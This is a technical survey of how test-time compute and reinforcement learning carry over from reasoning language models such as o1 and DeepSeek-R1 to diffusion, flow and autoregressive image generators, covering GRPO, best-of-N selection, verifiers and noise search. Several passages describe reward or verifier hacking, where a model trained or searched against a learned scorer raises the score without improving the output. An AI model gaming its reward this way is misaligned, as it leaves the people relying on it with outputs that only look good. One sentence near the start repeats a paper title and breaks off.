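# Test-time compute and reinforcement learning in image and video generation: what carries over from reasoning language models

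## Reasoning in language models, and how image and video generators work

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or video on request. It uses computation during training and again each time it produces something, and test-time compute is the computation used in this second stage. For years it was small and more or less fixed, since language models answered immediately and image generators ran for a set number of steps. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released o1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which does the same and has weights that anyone can download. Both models became good at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a rule scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring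 ones more likely. Later models have surpassed both but use the same approach. Since o1 and R1 came out, developers of image and video generators have been trying to adopt it too.

How much of it they can borrow depends partly on why it works for text and partly on how a picture gets made.

### Written reasoning in o1 and R1

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. A model that must give the product of 17 and 24 immediately has only a pass or two to compute 408. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, it gets dozens of passes, and later tokens can use the partial results. This written working is called a chain of thought. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a long study of R1's reasoning, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) trace it back to prompting, where telling ordinary language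 models to go step by step was enough to make them write intermediate steps and to improve their answers.

o1 reasoned at much greater length than earlier models, and it learned to do so in training. The main evidence in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model, is two plots of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam with whole-number answers for strong American high-school students. One shows accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used at test time. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved about 9% of the problems on the first attempt, and o1 solved 74%.

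OpenAI did not release its training recipe or the raw reasoning, but DeepSeek published its method. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than anything OpenAI released. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had learned only to continue text, and trained it on questions with checkable answers. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. A second, equally weighted rule rewarded the model for putting its working between two markers before the answer. Nobody supplied examples of good reasoning, and no rule graded the working itself. During training, this model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 problems. Its answers also grew steadily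 longer, with more passages that revisited an earlier step or tried another approach.

Length and accuracy rose together in that run, which does not prove that one caused the other. But both jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, at around step 8,200 of 10,400, which suggests a causal link. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the same work, reports results on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. The finished R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with about 711 tokens.

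More length is not always better, though. Marjanović and colleagues sampled R1 many times on the same problems and sorted the samples by length. On AIME problems accuracy rose with length up to some point and then fell. Multiplication gave the same curve for numbers of seven to eleven digits; the model nearly always got smaller products right and nearly always got products beyond twelve digits wrong, whatever the length. On easy school problems they could cut R1 off early and halve its output with little loss. They found a similar sweet spot in two later reasoning models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Since R1 itself determined how long each sample ran, some of the decline probably reflects attempts that had already gone wrong and kept going, and Marjanović and colleagues do not take their result as evidence against spending more at test time. A cleaner warning comes from *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in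 Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025)

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a small vision-language model directly for writing more. Its answers grew much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Long reasoning helps when training on correct answers has shaped what the extra tokens contain.

### Selection, the older use of test-time compute

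A second way to use more compute on an answer is to sample many answers and select one. On AIME problems, o1's accuracy rose from 74% to 83% when OpenAI drew 64 samples per problem and took the most common answer. It reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 samples and kept the one that a learned scoring function ranked highest. The latter procedure is called best-of-N, which means generating N outputs, scoring them with a verifier, and keeping the best. A verifier can be a program or another model.

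Choosing among samples helps only if at least one of them is correct. The chance of that with k samples is called pass@k. For R1 on AIME 2024, pass@1 is 79.8% and pass@64 is 90.0%, so a flawless verifier choosing among 64 samples would score 90.0%. Voting helps very little for a model that does not reason at length. With 64 samples, GPT-4o went from 9.3% to 13.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the fact that independent samples do not build on one another, whereas a model can return to its own mistakes within a chain of thought. This matters for images because best-of-N, which also draws its samples independently, is by far the easiest of these methods to apply to an image generator. Simple voting does not transfer to images because it counts matching final answers, such as the number at the end of an AIME solution, and two good pictures of a dog have no such answer in common. An image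 generator therefore needs a verifier from the start.

### GRPO on text

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model would normally do on a question, to distinguish a good answer from an ordinary answer to an easy question. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate that baseline. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline.

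A step runs as follows. The current model writes a group of G answers to one question (16 for R1), and the reward rule gives each answer i a score rᵢ. Each answer then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To prevent abrupt changes to the model, training clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, which limits how far a single batch can move it, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

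Take a group of four in which only the first answer is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing gives advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, which add up to zero. The update makes every token of the first answer more likely, its reasoning included, and makes the other three answers less likely. Had three of the four been correct, each of them would have received +0.58 and the lone failure −1.73. Had all four failed, every deviation would be zero, and the question would teach the model nothing. (A small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero.)

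The division by the standard deviation has side effects. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87; in a group with eight correct, each gets +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions whose answers vary little, and reports that some researchers drop the division, at the price of giving less weight to rare successes on hard questions. *OR Else* (2026) makes the related point that the estimate depends on the group's size, on the diversity of its rewards and even on which formula for the standard deviation one uses. (Dividing by G − 1 instead of G turns the +1.73 above into +1.5.)

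These details matter little when rewards are 0 or 1, but they matter more when the reward comes from a learned scorer, as it often does for images. If a scorer gives four pictures 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.70, the differences may be noise, yet the formula turns the scores into +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. That is almost as strong a signal as a right answer among wrong ones would produce.

In training R1, Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because models in large-scale training learn to raise such a score without improving the answer, a failure also known as verifier hacking. They did use learned preference rewards in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, and they report that more steps of this kind may lead to hacking. They regard tasks without a reliable verifier as an open problem for the method. Most image generation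 lacks such a verifier. A program can count the cars in a picture, with some error, but no check on a picture is as reliable as comparing an AIME solution with the known answer.

The size of the base model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and longer answers merely became repetitive. The team saw gains once it moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters.

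### Three families of generator

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Wan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*, a survey, give the standard account of diffusion. Training takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As the noise level t rises, ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so xₜ goes from an almost intact image to almost pure noise. A network takes xₜ, the noise level and the caption as input and learns to predict the noise. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current image and the sampler removes some of it. The starting noise is the seed, and a different seed gives a different image for the same prompt.

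Flow models use a simpler path, commonly a straight line between the image x₀ and noise ε, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε. The network learns to predict the direction along this line, ε − x₀, and the sampler moves from t = 1 back to t = 0 in small steps. Sampling is usually deterministic once the seed is fixed, which is a problem for GRPO because it requires the probability of each output. The next section covers the remedy.

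A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and the denoising network takes these same numbers as input at every step. To make the image follow the prompt more closely, most systems run the denoising network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and push the result further in the direction the prompt moves it. The compute used for an image is measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the denoising network runs, so 50 steps with this doubling take 100 evaluations. Video generators apply the same procedure to a block of frames, and most denoise all the frames of a clip together rather than one after another.

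Autoregressive image models work much more like language models. A tokenizer cuts an image into a grid of patches and replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 384 by 384 pixel image becomes a sequence of 576 tokens. A network predicts these tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence back into pixels. The network assigns each token a probability, as a language model does, so GRPO applies almost unchanged.

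Unified models read and write text and also generate images. Some, such as Emu3 and Janus-Pro, generate images as tokens. Others combine a language model with a diffusion generator. In Qwen-Image and BLIP3-o, the language model supplies features that condition the generator, while BAGEL performs both functions within one transformer. Because unified models can write, they can generate a passage of text, called a think block, before the image.

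### One context or two

A language model writes its reasoning and its answer as one sequence. When R1 generates its final answer, it can attend directly to every token of its reasoning, using the same weights that generated that reasoning. Rewarding the answer therefore also trains the reasoning, because one network produces both. The model can also write a tentative answer, test it and replace it before it finishes.

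When a language model reasons before a diffusion model draws, its text must pass through a text encoder into a separate renderer, which was trained on images and captions without chains of thought. The reasoning can determine what the picture should contain. If a prompt asks for the plant people often give on Mother's Day, the language model can work out that this means a carnation, a word the renderer handles well. If the prompt asks for five cars on a street, there is nothing to work out. The language model can repeat that there should be five, evenly spaced along the kerb, and the renderer may still draw six. The language model also has no access to the half-finished image unless the system decodes it and feeds it back through a vision model. In training, a reward on the finished picture can update the language model while the renderer stays fixed, or the renderer while the text stays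 fixed, but updating both takes extra machinery.

Unified models narrow this gap, especially those that place text and image tokens in a single sequence. With a shared context, the image part can use the reasoning, but it may not have learned to do so in training.

### Two benchmarks, and what might carry over

Two sets of test prompts recur in this literature. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) contains 553 prompts built from simple templates that ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, such as a photo of two named objects side by side. An object detector and a colour classifier mark each image right or wrong. These marks agreed with those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

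*WISE* (Niu, Ning et al., 2025) tests image generators with 1,000 prompts, most of which don't name the thing to be drawn. One, for example, asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument. GPT-4o grades each picture, with 70% of the weight on whether it matches what the prompt implies and the rest on realism and looks.

A difference of a few points near the top of GenEval is now weak evidence that one method beats another. The best open model that Ghosh and colleagues tested in 2023 got 61% of images right, while *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly revises an image against a checklist, reaches 94%. *EPIC* (2026), which scores 90%, uses the benchmark only as a secondary test because it is close to saturation and because its detector fails some images that satisfy the prompt.

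Four techniques might carry over from language models, and a system can use any of them without the others. Selection and written reasoning use compute at test time and leave the model's weights fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The fourth, treating a video's own frames as the intermediate steps of reasoning, has no exact precedent in text.

| Candidate | In language models | In image and video generators | What it depends on |
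|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Draw many answers; vote, or keep the one a verifier ranks highest | Draw many seeds and keep the best image or clip | A verifier that can tell good outputs from bad |
| Written reasoning | A chain of thought in the same context as the answer | A think block before the image | A renderer that can act on the extra text |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO on answers that a program can check | GRPO on images, or on the text written before them | A reward that keeps its meaning as training goes on |
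| Frames as reasoning | Nearest equivalent: the chain of thought itself | A clip whose frames work through a problem, such as a path through a maze | Frames that contain real intermediate steps |

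## What the mathematics of sampling and selection predicts

Selection is the easiest of the four techniques to analyse, since best-of-N consists of independent draws followed by a ranking. Suppose the quality of a model's images for one prompt follows a normal distribution and a perfect verifier picks the best of N images. The expected quality of the chosen image is then 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. Each fourfold increase in compute adds less than the one before (1.03, then 0.74, then 0.58). Reaching three standard deviations takes several hundred images. The standard deviation here is the spread among the model's own images for that prompt, so if a model draws six cars every time someone asks for five, generating more images won't correct the count.

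### Imperfect verifiers

Real verifiers are not perfect, and the loss is easy to work out. Call the verifier's score S and the true quality Q, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation r between them. Then

Q = r · S + √(1 − r²) · E

where E is the part of quality that the verifier misses. Picking the image with the highest S pushes S up to the expected maximum of N draws. It does nothing for E, which is independent of S and stays at zero on average. The expected gain is therefore r times the gain from a perfect verifier, whatever N is. With r = 0.5, it takes 32 images to match what a perfect verifier gets from 4.

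*Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (Jiang, Lu and Gao, 2026) proves this rule and tests it on video generators, where the measured correlation accounted for about 63% of the variation in the share of the available gain that a verifier recovered. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) derives the same formula and compares it with a real language-model judge. The judge's correlation with quality was 0.27, but it recovered only 21% of the available gain, mainly because it often gave several candidates the same score. An image judge that scores from one to five is likely to have the same problem.

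The rule also assumes that r is the same among the highest-scoring images as among ordinary ones, which tends to be false under heavy optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimizing language models too hard against a learned reward eventually lowers the true objective, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Real quality can therefore decline, whereas the formula above only predicts that it levels off.

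### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and can make any image at most N times as likely to appear. Suppose all the images a model could produce for a prompt are ranked from worst (0) to best (1). The rank u of an ordinary sample is uniformly distributed over that range, while the rank of the best of N samples has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, which is never larger than N. With best-of-32, an image that the model produces once in 10,000 tries therefore appears in at most 0.32% of the selected results.

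The usual measure of the whole shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected outputs have become. Averaging log(N · uᴺ⁻¹) over the selected ranks gives

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. For N = 32 this is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), which corresponds to outputs that are typically about 12 times as likely as before. Many papers had used the formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With a fair coin and a preference for heads, for example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 however large N gets, because there is nothing beyond "always heads" to move to. The bound is nearly exact when no single output is likely to come up twice, which is the normal situation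 for images.

| N | Gain with a perfect verifier (standard deviations) | Gain with r = 0.5 | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 3.17 |

A think block is not subject to this limit because it changes the text that the renderer receives, and therefore the distribution that the images are sampled from. An image that almost never appeared before could in principle become common.

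### pass@k when prompts differ in difficulty

Many prompts have a right-or-wrong criterion, and for these the useful quantity is pass@k. If a model solves one prompt with probability p, then for that prompt

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, and plugging in the measured rate gives answers that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced an estimator without this bias. Given n samples of which m are correct, it computes the chance that k of them, drawn without replacement, include at least one correct one:

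pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct images out of 32, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.44, and the plug-in formula gives 0.40.

For each prompt, one should compute the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds, and then average over prompts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from text. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten tries would succeed on 96% of them. The measured per-problem rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and the extra tries go mostly to problems it could already solve.

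*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of failing all k attempts at a single problem shrinks exponentially with k. The average over a benchmark can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough problems have success rates close to zero. For example, if every problem had a 50% success rate, ten attempts would all fail about once in a thousand times. If success rates were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but the average chance that all k attempts fail would be 1/(k + 1), or 9% for ten attempts. GenEval mixes easy single-object prompts with hard prompts about position, so its average score is a poor guide to the gain from more samples.

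Solving a prompt in one of k samples helps only if the verifier then finds that sample. Suppose it accepts a correct image with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits a random accepted image. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct one is

S = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

As N grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted images that are correct. With p = 0.2 and a good detector (τ = 0.9, f = 0.1), pass@16 is 97%, but the system submits a correct image only 69% of the time, and more samples cannot raise that above 69.2%. Adding judges helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the false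 acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate.

If a system instead submits the top-scoring image, its accuracy ceiling is the share of correct images at the top of the verifier's scale. That share can be higher or lower than the average among accepted images, depending on what kinds of incorrect images the verifier scores highest.

### Why extra denoising steps stop helping

Long before o1, image generators could use more test-time compute by running more denoising steps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains flatten at a few dozen steps.

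Deterministic sampling solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) numerically, and the solution has two sources of error. Discretization error comes from taking finite steps along a curved path. Approximation error comes from the network, whose predicted direction is slightly wrong at every point. *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) bounds the total error by the sum of a term that grows with the step size and a term for the network's error that does not depend on step size. If the two terms are equal at 25 steps, going to 50 steps removes a quarter of the total and going to 100 removes another eighth, but adding steps can never remove more than half. Errors from early steps also carry forward into later ones.

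Adding random noise during sampling, which turns the equation into a stochastic differential equation (SDE), helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues show that the noise partly erases errors from earlier steps. SDE samplers need more steps than deterministic ones to produce good images, but eventually produce better ones. Their Restart method gets some of the speed of deterministic samplers and some of the quality of SDE samplers by repeatedly adding a large amount of noise and denoising again without randomness. *Solving Diffusion Inverse Problems with Restart Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies the same idea to image restoration. These methods still only improve how well the sampler solves the equation that the network has learned. A longer chain of thought can produce a partial result that was not there before, whereas a hundred more denoising steps mostly bring the sampler closer to the image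 that the seed and the network had already determined. The obvious way to use a larger compute budget is therefore to try more seeds. At 100 function evaluations per image, best-of-16 takes 1,600 evaluations, plus the compute for the verifier.

### Turning a flow model into a policy

Reinforcement learning could make the images from good seeds common, so that users need not search for them each time. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, needs the ratio between each output's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio takes a lot of computation for a deterministic flow model, and such a model's outputs for a given prompt vary only with the seed. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by adding noise at every sampling step.

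The ordinary sampler follows dx = v dt, where v is the predicted direction and t falls from 1 to 0. Adding noise of strength σ on its own would spread the results out and spoil them. A compensating push toward more probable images cancels the spreading:

dx = [v − (σ²/2) · ∇log p(x)] dt + σ dw

The term dw is fresh random noise, and ∇log p, called the score, is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Because dt is negative, the term with the minus sign moves the image in that direction. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how drift and noise change a probability distribution, shows that this process has the same distribution of images as the original process at every noise level.

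The network doesn't output the score, but v contains it. With x = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε and v = ε − x₀, the sum x + (1 − t)v works out to exactly ε. So the trained network's v yields an estimate of the noise, and the score is minus that estimate divided by t. Substituting gives the sampler that Flow-GRPO uses:

dx = [v + (σ²/2t) · (x + (1 − t)v)] dt + σ dw

Each step removes a little more of the estimated noise than usual and puts new noise in its place.

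The match is exact only for infinitely small steps. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that at finite step sizes this sampler adds too much variance, which builds up and makes the images harder to judge. Liu and colleagues' 40-step samples looked the same with and without the added noise, but at 10 steps the noise caused drifting colours and blurred detail. They still trained on 10-step samples, because GRPO only compares images within a group and all of them are degraded in the same way. They used 40 steps for evaluation.

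With finite steps, the next noisy image x′ is a draw from a normal distribution. The network sets its mean μ, and the noise schedule fixes its variance at σ²|Δt|. The likelihood ratio is then simple:

ratio = exp[ (‖x′ − μ_old‖² − ‖x′ − μ_new‖²) / (2σ²|Δt|) ]

Take a single number instead of an image, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an old mean of 0. Suppose the sampler drew 0.1. If an update moves the mean to 0.02, the ratio is e^0.18, about 1.20, so the draw has become 20% more likely. The rest of the update works as it does for text, with groups of 24 images. The penalty for drifting from the original model is proportional to the KL divergence, which for two normal distributions of equal variance is

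KL = ‖μ_new − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²|Δt|)

In the example above, a move of 0.02 from the original mean costs 0.02 nats.

Each finished image gets one reward, which every denoising step shares, so a step that settled the layout gets the same credit as one that sharpened fine details. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes many later methods that try to divide the credit better, for instance by branching the denoising process midway and comparing the branches.

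### Can the policy search more widely?

A language model can learn to spread out its token probabilities if training rewards it for trying unusual continuations. But the Flow-GRPO network controls only the mean of each step, and the amount of noise is set in advance. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, conclude that such a policy cannot widen its search on a prompt where every sample fails.

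Within one prompt, this makes reinforcement learning much like best-of-N. The update can only favour the better images in a group, and a group in which every image fails an all-or-nothing criterion gives the update no signal about that criterion. A group of 24 contains no success about 8% of the time for a prompt with a 10% success rate, and about 79% of the time for a prompt with a 1% success rate. Training would then make the model produce more often what the base model already produced in some of its samples, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening.

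I would not read the fixed noise as a hard barrier, though.

The network still controls how noise turns into an image, so the variety of the images can change even when the noise does not. The noise setting is also a design choice. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to decide, at each step, which parts of the half-finished image get more noise and which get less, and rewards it when a group's scores differ widely. On GenEval2, a newer test with several requirements per prompt, the resulting generator scored 0.57, against 0.50 for Flow-GRPO. Raising the noise evenly to the same average variance gave a score of 0.44 in a single run. The second network mostly redistributes noise, so it does not simply search more on hard prompts.

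Training can also get around the limit without depending on the noise, because all prompts share one set of weights. If a model fails at "a cup left of an umbrella" because its attention to the word "left" is weak, successes on other prompts with "left" change the weights in a way that helps this prompt too, even if the model never got it right in training. Zhang and Liu call the result unlocking, meaning that the trained model solves prompts that the base model never solved in many samples. They expect it only when many prompts fail for the same reason, the model sometimes succeeds on some of them, and such prompts make up enough of the training mix.

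A failure tied to one word should be harder to correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open flow model in Zhang and Liu's study, draws "a purple bear" as a toy, and the detector labels the toy a teddy bear and marks it wrong. Learning about cups and umbrellas doesn't help with this, and the KL penalty discourages changes in how the model interprets the word. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Zhang and Liu test its consequences without measuring whether updates for different prompts point in the same direction.

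### Rewards for pictures

All of this depends on the reward. In Iyengar's formula, an exact check, like the one on AIME answers, has f close to zero and a ceiling close to 100%. Image rewards are only partial checks, and Flow-GRPO's three rewards are typical.

For counting, GenEval's object detector counts the objects in the image and the reward is 1 − |found − requested| / requested, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For written text, a text-recognition program reads the text in the image and the reward falls with the number of wrong or missing letters, so "HELO" for "HELLO" gets 0.8. For general appeal, the reward is the score from PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

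The first two check something definite but ignore everything else about the picture. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a detector gives full marks to an image of four giraffes even if it is ugly. Scores also depend on the exact rule. GenEval's official rule accepts an image with more objects than the prompt requested, while the stricter rule behind Flow-GRPO's full reward does not. On the same images from the base model, Zhang and Liu got 0.64 with the first rule and 0.51 with the second. PickScore covers the whole picture, but its only ground truth is what people tend to prefer, and a generator can learn to score well on it with a single glossy style. The KL penalty is a partial defence because it limits how far the images can drift in ways the reward ignores.

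### Predictions to test

- Quality should rise with N and flatten, and a better verifier should raise the whole curve. Seeds should keep paying after denoising steps have stopped.
- A narrow verifier's own score should keep rising after independent measures have stalled or begun to fall.
- Where reinforcement learning only sharpens, one image from the trained model should match the best of a modest number from the base model, picked by the same verifier. pass@32 should barely move, and images for the same prompt should become more alike.
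- Where it unlocks, pass@32 should rise, and prompts with no success in 32 base samples should become solvable. Such a prompt could still have a success rate of up to about 9%, so a careful test has to draw more samples before calling it unsolved.
- Sharpening should show up early in training and on most kinds of prompt. Unlocking should take longer and appear where many training prompts share the same failure.
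- Without the KL penalty, a model should give up its own readings of words more easily, at some cost in image quality or variety.

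## Search experiments: spending more compute on a single image

In a January 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues showed that the gains from extra denoising steps level off. They also tested fixing the number of steps and spending the extra compute on searching for better starting noise. Their design combines a verifier with an algorithm that picks the next noise to try, and most later search papers build on it.

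### Searching for good noise

The first experiments used a deterministic sampler and SiT-XL, a model that generates 256 by 256 pixel images of a named class, such as goldfish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every final image took 250 NFEs, the best setting for this model. All further compute went into the search, which used 50 NFEs to draft an image from each candidate noise.

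Ma and colleagues compared three algorithms. Random search is best-of-N over starting noises. Zero-order search is a form of hill climbing. It starts from one random noise, samples N others at a small fixed distance from it, generates and scores an image from each, moves to the best noise, and repeats. Four neighbours per round worked about as well as more. Following the verifier's gradient instead of sampling neighbours took more compute and brought no significant advantage.

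Search over paths denoises N images to an intermediate noise level, makes M copies of each and adds a little fresh noise to every copy. It then removes more noise than it added, so each round ends closer to a finished image. The verifier picks the N copies that go into the next round. Because verifiers are designed for clean images, the network takes one extra step at each check to estimate the finished image.

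The verifiers differed in how much information about the final test they used. An oracle verifier scores images with the test itself. ImageNet studies usually report Inception Score, which rises when a classifier recognises the images confidently, and FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real photographs. Lower FID is better, and a lack of variety raises it. Selecting directly on either measure improved it substantially. Nobody has such a verifier in practice, but the result shows that some seeds are much better than others.

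A supervised verifier is given only the requested class. In these experiments it was CLIP or DINO, two general image-recognition networks, and the search kept the image that scored highest for that class. A self-supervised verifier doesn't need the class. It compares the model's estimate of the image shortly before the end of denoising with the finished image, and the search favors seeds for which the two are similar. On ImageNet, this similarity correlated strongly with the classifier's score, and selecting on it also worked. It worked less well on text prompts, probably because the similarity score ignores the prompt.

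With the supervised verifiers, random search kept raising Inception Score as compute grew, but the images became less varied. A classifier scores each image separately and scores the most typical examples of a class highest, so it doesn't reward variety across a set. Ma and colleagues called this verifier hacking, after reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Zero-order search and search over paths, which change a candidate only slightly in each round, lost less variety.

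### Text prompts

The text-to-image experiments used FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model with 12 billion parameters, and DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. A search budget of 2,880 NFEs covers 96 images per prompt at 30 NFEs each. The verifiers were an aesthetic predictor, which rates looks without using the prompt; CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text; ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings; and an ensemble that averages each candidate's rank on the other three. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search, graded the selected images from 0 to 100.

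| Verifier guiding random search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching with each verifier raises that verifier's own score the most. Searching for better-looking images makes them match their prompts slightly less well, and vice versa. But the Gemini grade rises in every row, so the search did more than exploit the verifiers. The gain is modest, at most four points out of 100 for about 96 times the compute, and was graded by a language model rather than human raters.

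Random search also beat zero-order search and search over paths on DrawBench, where the two scored 87.3 and 86.8 with the ensemble. Ma and colleagues explain that DrawBench scores rate each image separately and don't penalize lost variety, so the best method is the one that most quickly finds the image the verifier rates highest.

The best verifier depends on the task. T2I-CompBench uses separate vision models to check whether an image matches its prompt in colour, shape, texture, position and number. Ma and colleagues used the 1,800 prompts in its validation set. With 64 images per prompt, ImageReward raised the score for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.32 and the score for numbers from 0.62 to 0.68, while the aesthetic predictor lowered the score for texture from 0.63 to 0.58.

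Search can partly make up for a smaller model. PixArt-Σ is much smaller than FLUX.1-dev, but with search it got a Gemini grade of 85.6, against 84.3 for FLUX.1-dev without search, and used about a tenth of the compute per image. On ImageNet, though, the smallest SiT model started too far behind the larger ones for search to close the gap.

### Judging half-drawn images

Language-model researchers had found that a verifier that checks each step of a solution can outperform one that checks only the final answer. The same month, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Guo who led the DeepSeek paper) tested this idea on image generation in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*. They used Show-o, which fills in an image's tokens over 18 steps, so there is a partial image to check after each step. Show-o's baseline GenEval score was 0.53.

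Their final-image verifier was LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It answers yes or no to whether an image accurately represents the prompt, and the system keeps whichever of 20 images has the highest probability of "yes". The step verifier answers the same question about partial images, and generation continues from the most promising one. The researchers then trained both verifiers further on labelled images from Show-o. To label a partial image, they had Show-o finish it four times and called it promising if any of the four finished images was correct.

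The experiments also included direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of images for the same prompt, one good and one bad, to make it more likely to produce the good one.

| Method on Show-o | GenEval |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.53 |
| Best of 20, final-image verifier (before / after training it) | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Best of 20, step verifier (before / after training it) | 0.53 / 0.55 |
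| DPO, one round / two rounds | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| Two rounds of DPO, then best of 20 | 0.72 |
| The same, with the verifier also guiding the DPO training | 0.75 |

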